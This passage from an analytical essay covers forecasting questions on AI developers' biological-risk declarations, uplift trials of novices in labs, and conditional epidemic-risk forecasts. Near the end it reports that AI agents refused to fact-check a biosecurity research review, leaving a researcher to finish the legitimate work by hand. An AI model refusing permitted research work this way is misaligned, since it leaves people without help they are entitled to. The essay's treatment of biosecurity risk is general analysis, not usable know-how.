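9. Disputes: Three named people decide by majority, using only published documents, and publish their reasons within 14 days. They may not forecast on the question or have a financial interest in any AI developer.

### Testing it on four past dates

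The question can be tested on past events by changing its dates, company and threshold. The table shows how each clause would have applied.

| Clause | 22 May 2025: Anthropic, CBRN-3 | 17 July 2025: OpenAI, High | 24 February 2026: Anthropic, CBRN-4 | 26 May 2026: Anthropic, novel weapons (February wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | No statement that Claude Opus 4 had reached it | No statement that ChatGPT agent had reached it | No qualifying statement | No qualifying statement |
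| Precaution | Excludes the ASL-3 activation | Excludes "treat this launch as High" | No effect | No effect |
| Models | Would allow Opus 4 | Would allow ChatGPT agent | No effect | No effect |
| Threshold | Policy wording overrides the looser footnote | Framework wording overrides the system card's paraphrase | Panel has to compare old and new wording | New wording fails the test, so the question closes on 25 May |
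| Source | Anthropic's documents count | The system card counts, press reports do not | The new policy counts | The new policy counts |
| Silence | No effect before the deadline | No effect before the deadline | No effect unless the question closes | Produces NO at the early close |
| Reversal | Nothing to reverse | Nothing to reverse | Nothing to reverse | Nothing to reverse |
| Annulment | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
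| Disputes | The text is clear | The text is clear | Panel rules on the replacement | Panel confirms the early close if someone objects |
| Result | Stays open | Stays open | Probably stays open | NO |

If the precaution clause had counted precautions instead of excluding them, the question would have resolved YES on both 2025 announcements after the two-week wait. The answer would not have changed if Anthropic had removed the ASL-3 protections after 5 June.

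The source clause matters most in July. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that OpenAI had "officially classified" the product as a high biological risk. A resolver relying on that article could have answered YES, even though OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence.

In February 2026, a question on CBRN-3 could easily have continued, because Anthropic's new threshold for known weapons was narrower. If its deadline was late enough, it would have resolved YES that September, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. The outcome for a question on CBRN-4 is less clear. A model that could help an expert-backed team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19 would probably also substantially help a state programme. But a state programme might already have the knowledge that a smaller team lacked, so the panel would have to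 decide.

In May 2026, the outcome depends almost entirely on the threshold clause. The model question resolves NO because of the rewrite. If the clause had specified a fixed version, the question would have stayed open, and the resolver might have had to judge Claude Mythos 5 against a threshold that Anthropic had stopped using. With a loose "or equivalent" clause, the question would have moved to the new threshold and also stayed open, because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it.

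The model question still leaves some things unsettled, including whether Anthropic's judgment is correct, which no clause can establish. Anthropic might also write that a model "probably meets" the threshold or "is at or near" it, and the panel would have to decide whether that is a determination. A NO could mean that the model fell short, that Anthropic was unsure, that it kept its conclusion private or that it rewrote the threshold. A companion question on whether Anthropic will replace the threshold before the deadline would at least show how much of the probability of NO comes from a possible rewrite.

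### A model question on a government finding

Agencies rarely rate models, so this question asks for a measurement.

*Will the US or UK government's AI testing body report by 31 December 2027 that a named AI model helped people do biological work?*

1. Event: The question resolves YES if either body publishes a study in which people with access to an AI model did better on a biological task than people without it. The body must describe the difference as statistically significant or give a 95% confidence interval that excludes no difference.
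2. Model: The study must identify at least one model by its public name and report the result for that model separately. "A leading model" and "Model A" do not count.
3. Source: The two bodies are the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, or any public body that takes over their testing of AI models. The body must publish the finding as its own. A partner company's publication does not count.
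4. Date: The study must become publicly available between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC), whatever the date on its cover. Drafts and preliminary results count if they include the figures.
5. Silence: If no qualifying study is public by the deadline, the question resolves NO, even if a classified study exists.
6. Fallback: If a body removes the study from its website, an archived copy counts. If both bodies close without a successor, the question closes that day and resolves on what they had published.
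7. Reversal: The resolver waits 30 days after publication. If the body corrects or withdraws the study in that time, the later version or the withdrawal counts. Later changes do not.
8. Annulment: The platform annuls the question only if a qualifying study was already public before 1 January 2027.
9. Disputes: A panel of three decides under the same rules as for the developer question. At least one member must be able to judge the statistics.

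The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents UK AISI's finding on non-experts and virology protocols as a result for AI models in general, so the finding would not have qualified. GAO's covert tests would have failed for several reasons, including that GAO gave the products random labels. Excluding them is a loss, because both are serious government work. But if the question didn't require a named model, its answer would no longer be informative about any particular model.

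Requiring a statistically significant result is also a compromise, because a large study could find a significant but trivial benefit and a small one could miss an important benefit. The writer could require a minimum effect, such as a doubling of the success rate, but agencies measure success in different ways, and a single cut-off might not fit the study an agency eventually publishes.

### Precise wording or discretion

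Adding clauses to a question can't entirely remove the need for judgment. An early forecasting tournament asked whether there would be a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea, and defined this by whether someone died. The organisers wanted to know about military aggression, but the question resolved because a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. The definition was clear enough to apply, but it counted an event that had little to do with military aggression.

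A resolver with discretion could have ignored the stabbing, but forecasters would then have had to predict the resolver's decision as well as the event. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil warns that some forecasters will avoid such questions, either because they dislike the added risk or because they find guessing an arbiter's opinion less interesting than answering the original question.

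Precise wording works best for things that are unlikely to change, such as dates, publishers and whether a precaution counts, but thresholds do change. Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between February and May 2026, two of which changed the wording of its biological thresholds. The developer question therefore lets its panel judge replacement thresholds, but only on whether every model that met the new wording would also meet the old. People can disagree about that, but much less than about whether two thresholds are "equivalent" or what the question's author wanted to know.

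The panel can also make its decisions easier to predict by ruling on past announcements before the question opens. It could publish short, reasoned decisions on the ASL-3 activation, the ChatGPT agent launch and the two threshold rewrites. If forecasters disagreed with a decision, the writer could still change the criteria without affecting anyone's score.

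## What a resolved question says about biological risk

When a question about a developer's declaration resolves YES, readers may take this as evidence that the developer acted, that its model has the dangerous capability, or that an attack has become more likely. Each claim after the first needs evidence beyond what supports the one above it in the table.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can provide it |
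|---|---|---|
| The developer acted | A dated statement in a system card, Risk Report or announcement | The developer |
| The model has the capability | A comparison of people working with and without the model on realistic tasks | Anyone able to run a trial with human participants |
| The risk of an attack rose | Information about would-be attackers, their access to materials and how well safeguards work | Intelligence agencies in part, otherwise experts making estimates |

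A YES resolution usually makes the first claim almost certain, because the resolver has read the statement. It also gives some support to the second claim, and how much depends on how readily the developer makes such statements.

### How much a declaration says about the model

Suppose a developer launches 200 models, half of which have crossed a biological threshold, and makes a declaration for 80% of the models that have crossed it and 30% of those that haven't. It then makes 80 correct declarations and 30 mistaken ones, so about 73% of the 110 declared models have crossed the threshold. Of the 90 models without a declaration, 20 have crossed it, or about 22%.

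This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(crossed | declared) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

P(crossed | silent) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22

Someone who began at 50% should therefore move to 73% after a declaration and to 22% after silence. The two rates are the ones used earlier to predict whether a company will declare. Changing them changes what a declaration is worth, even if the starting probability stays at 50%:

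| The developer's habit | Declares if crossed | Declares if not crossed | Chance of crossing after a declaration | Chance of crossing after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Declares only on positive evidence | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Declares whenever it is unsure | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |

If a developer makes a declaration whenever it is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold, the public learns almost nothing from its declarations. Its silence would be informative, but it would stay silent in only 3% of launches. If a developer instead waits for positive evidence, its declarations deserve a good deal of trust, but its silence is only weak evidence that a model hasn't crossed, because it often makes no declaration about models that have.

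Anthropic was close to the bottom row in May 2025, because it had decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next leading model whatever the tests showed. OpenAI's precautionary High ratings have probably moved it toward that row too. Anthropic's judgment in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities belongs nearer the middle row. These placements are all guesses, because nobody knows how often either company would have made such declarations if the facts had been different.

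Readers can also count the same evidence twice. A developer bases its decision partly on test scores that it then publishes in the system card. A reader who has already raised their estimate because of those scores should raise it less when they learn of the declaration, since only the unpublished evidence and the developer's judgment are new.

### Checking the labels in a laboratory

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CBRN-3 both concerned what a model adds to a beginner's abilities. The most direct test is to give beginners laboratory work and see whether those with a model do better. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's effect on biological work, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind.

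Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Staff gave participants objectives but no protocols, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

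The models included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3 a month before the trial began. For the last two weeks, participants also had GPT-5, whose main reasoning component OpenAI was treating as High. The trial therefore tested some of the models covered by the 2025 declarations with the developers' safety classifiers off, and the thresholds concern models in that unprotected state.

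The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
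| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences in the four laboratory tasks after the warm-up was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. People with AI models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. In Anthropic's May 2025 trial, where people wrote plans instead of doing laboratory work, Opus 4 had improved scores by a factor of 2.53. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that how much AI helps people write plans may be a poor predictor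 of how much it helps them do laboratory work.

Most forecasters had expected higher completion rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

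### How far the trial counts against the labels

The trial weakens the case that mid-2025 models had crossed a novice threshold, but by less than the headline result suggests. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

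Suppose a reader puts the chance that a model crossed the threshold at 73% after a declaration, and takes crossing to mean that the model triples a novice's odds. A trial like this would miss such an effect 27% of the time. If the model gave no help, the trial would find no effect about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the null result then lowers the reader's estimate from 73% to about 43%, or to about 64% if crossing means only a doubling of the odds. Neither company's threshold specifies a ratio, so two readers could accept all the data and still disagree about whether the model crossed it.

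The conditions of the trial bias the result in both directions. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. But participants had only eight weeks to work and only four hours of training in using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone more determined, or better at using the models, might have got more out of them.

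A later reanalysis suggests that the models themselves were part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports work by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which examined participants' conversations and notebooks. The DNA task they looked at begins with a computational step, in which participants choose the right pieces from a supplied collection. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

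But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. According to the reanalysis, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. The success rate at the practical step was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Nobody can know whether the others would have succeeded with the right pieces, and those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

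The trial is therefore a much better check on the declarations of 2025 than on those of late 2026. It could support both Anthropic's precaution for Opus 4 and its firmer judgment about Mythos 5.1 sixteen months later, if the models improved in between on the steps where they had misled people.

Computer-based tests show larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across several sets of biology questions and coding tasks. Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little over threefold. On SecureBio's virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI models and 5.1% without.

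Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review this research in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks, and that practical skill remains a substantial barrier. They warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. They also report that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory confirmation. That matters for a question about Anthropic's CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical label. Both labels concern novel threats and expert users, so a trial with novices can't test them.

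Some specialists think the practical barrier is weaker than it looks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives this view some support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for beginners, but about 94% of participants failed to complete the whole sequence. More evidence may come from a University of Virginia study of how well benchmark scores track what people can do in a laboratory, funded by a grant announced in UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

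### Did the survey's YES show that models had met the bar?

Epoch AI's article on the AI Digest survey infers from OpenAI's CBRN rating that models give non-experts meaningful uplift. Epoch AI writes that forecasts of the rating were too low because respondents didn't expect such uplift, "which turned out wrong", since GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old bar for High.

OpenAI had been more careful with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. That caveat doesn't contradict Epoch AI, because GPT-5.2 was a later model. But if OpenAI was still hedging in the biology section of its GPT-6 Astra card, a High rating for GPT-5.2 can't by itself show that GPT-5.2 had reached the threshold.

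Epoch AI also says its reading agrees with a study that it describes as showing that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. The description fits the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, but participants in that study underestimated how soon a model would match leading virologists on a written test, which measures the model alone. When Parry and colleagues asked similar groups to predict uplift among people in a laboratory, the median forecaster overestimated it.

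Epoch AI could still be right about GPT-5.2, which came out after Active Site's trial had ended. It hedged its claim appropriately with "seems", and the computer-based results show that models can help novices a great deal with part of the work. But the resolution is a weak basis for grading people's beliefs about biology. A respondent who gave 30% because they doubted that models could help novices may have been right about that and wrong only about how readily OpenAI would apply the label, yet the Brier score penalises them as much as if they had been wrong about the biology.

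### From capability to the risk of an attack

Firm proof that a model helps novices would not show how much more likely an attack had become. Chan and colleagues note that risk also depends on users' intentions and expertise, their access to laboratories and materials, and safeguards. They expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but still to lack practical skill. Organised groups can do more with the same information by pooling skills and equipment. A state programme may gain proportionally less because it starts with so much, but a modest improvement there could matter more.

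Nobody can measure the resulting risk directly, so the best available figures are forecasts. For its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Some 78% of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised the estimate for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and for several sets of safeguards. The medians for the experts were:

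| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

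The resolved question doesn't establish that the risk is 1.5% a year. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event, after o3 had passed the test, the median was still 0.3%. The two groups were different people, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that the first group had treated a high test score as a sign of practical help, which the score alone doesn't guarantee. Some of the added risk in the conditional forecast may also come from other technologies, which probably progress faster in a world where AI matches leading virologists in early 2026, so the forecast doesn't estimate how much risk AI itself causes.

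Parry and colleagues' study links uplift to risk more directly. The researchers asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. With this fivefold uplift, the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so forecasters expected risk to rise much less than laboratory success. After seeing the real results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

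These changes are much smaller than the disagreement among the forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold. If a firm declaration led forecasters in both groups to double their estimates, those estimates would still differ by the same factor.

### Why activating safeguards points both ways

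A declaration that comes with new safeguards is evidence that the model is dangerous, but the safeguards also make the model harder for an attacker to misuse. A rough calculation shows that the second effect could be larger. It uses the 73% and 22% chances from the Bayesian example and assumes that a model past the threshold brings the institute's 1.25% risk without safeguards and 0.4% with them, while the risk with a model below the threshold is 0.3%.

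- After a declaration, without safeguards: 0.73 × 1.25% + 0.27 × 0.3% ≈ 0.99%
- After a declaration, with safeguards: 0.73 × 0.4% + 0.27 × 0.3% ≈ 0.37%
- After silence, without safeguards: 0.22 × 1.25% + 0.78 × 0.3% ≈ 0.51%

On these numbers, the public is safer when a developer makes a declaration and applies safeguards than when it does neither, even though the declared model is more likely to be dangerous. So when a question resolves YES because safeguards were activated, the result can't be read simply as a warning that the public is at greater risk.

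However, these figures overstate how much the safeguards reduce risk. The institute's 0.4% assumes that leading models are not freely downloadable and that governments require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which no AI developer can bring about by activating its own safeguards. The 1.25% assumes that half of non-experts can make influenza virus, which is far beyond what OpenAI's or Anthropic's novice threshold requires. A reader who thinks the safeguards are easy to get past should put the middle figure closer to the first.

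Users can tell that safeguards are on more easily than they can tell whether they work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, describes asking AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner finished the checking by hand. The refusals show that the filters affect legitimate work, but not that they would stop someone who had spent weeks looking for a way around them.

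### The sceptic's case and the defender's

A sceptic would say that developers issue these labels about their own products and that no label can confirm a threat. The virologist Angela Rasmussen makes a version of this argument in her satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), which imagines virology laboratories that behave like AI companies, boasting about how dangerous their viruses are while letting them escape. She notes that real virologists answer to institutional, local and national regulators. She also regards many of the "scenarios" in biosecurity as speculation by people without evidence.

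The sceptic's position on the second and third claims is well supported. The companies apply precautionary labels without proof, and they say so. The largest laboratory trial of the labelled models found no significant uplift on its main measure. But a lack of confirmation isn't evidence of safety, especially when the trial could have missed a doubling of the odds. Satire about unsupported scenarios isn't evidence of what a model can do either.

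A defender would answer that a declaration is a dated act that burdens the developer and might not have happened. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 protections, so it didn't apply the label to every model. The defender can also cite one of the trial's co-authors, who argues in a piece for METR (2026) that developers should build protections before a trial finds an urgent need for them, because protections take months to develop and get better with use. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running, so a company that waited for such evidence would always be deciding about an old model.

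That is a good defence of the companies' decision to act, and it makes a declaration a sound basis for questions about what developers do. It gives less support to treating the label as evidence about biology, because if a company can rightly act before it knows the risk, its action doesn't show that it knew. The argument from cost is also weaker than it was, since the protections now exist and extending them to another model costs much less than building them did.

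The defender's best evidence about capability comes from cases where a different answer was plausible. A statement by Anthropic that a model had reached CB-2 would be such evidence, because the company judged three models in the summer and autumn of 2026 to be below that threshold and openly expressed doubt about one of those judgments. OpenAI's next precautionary High rating in biology would now add little, because few people expect the company to lower it.
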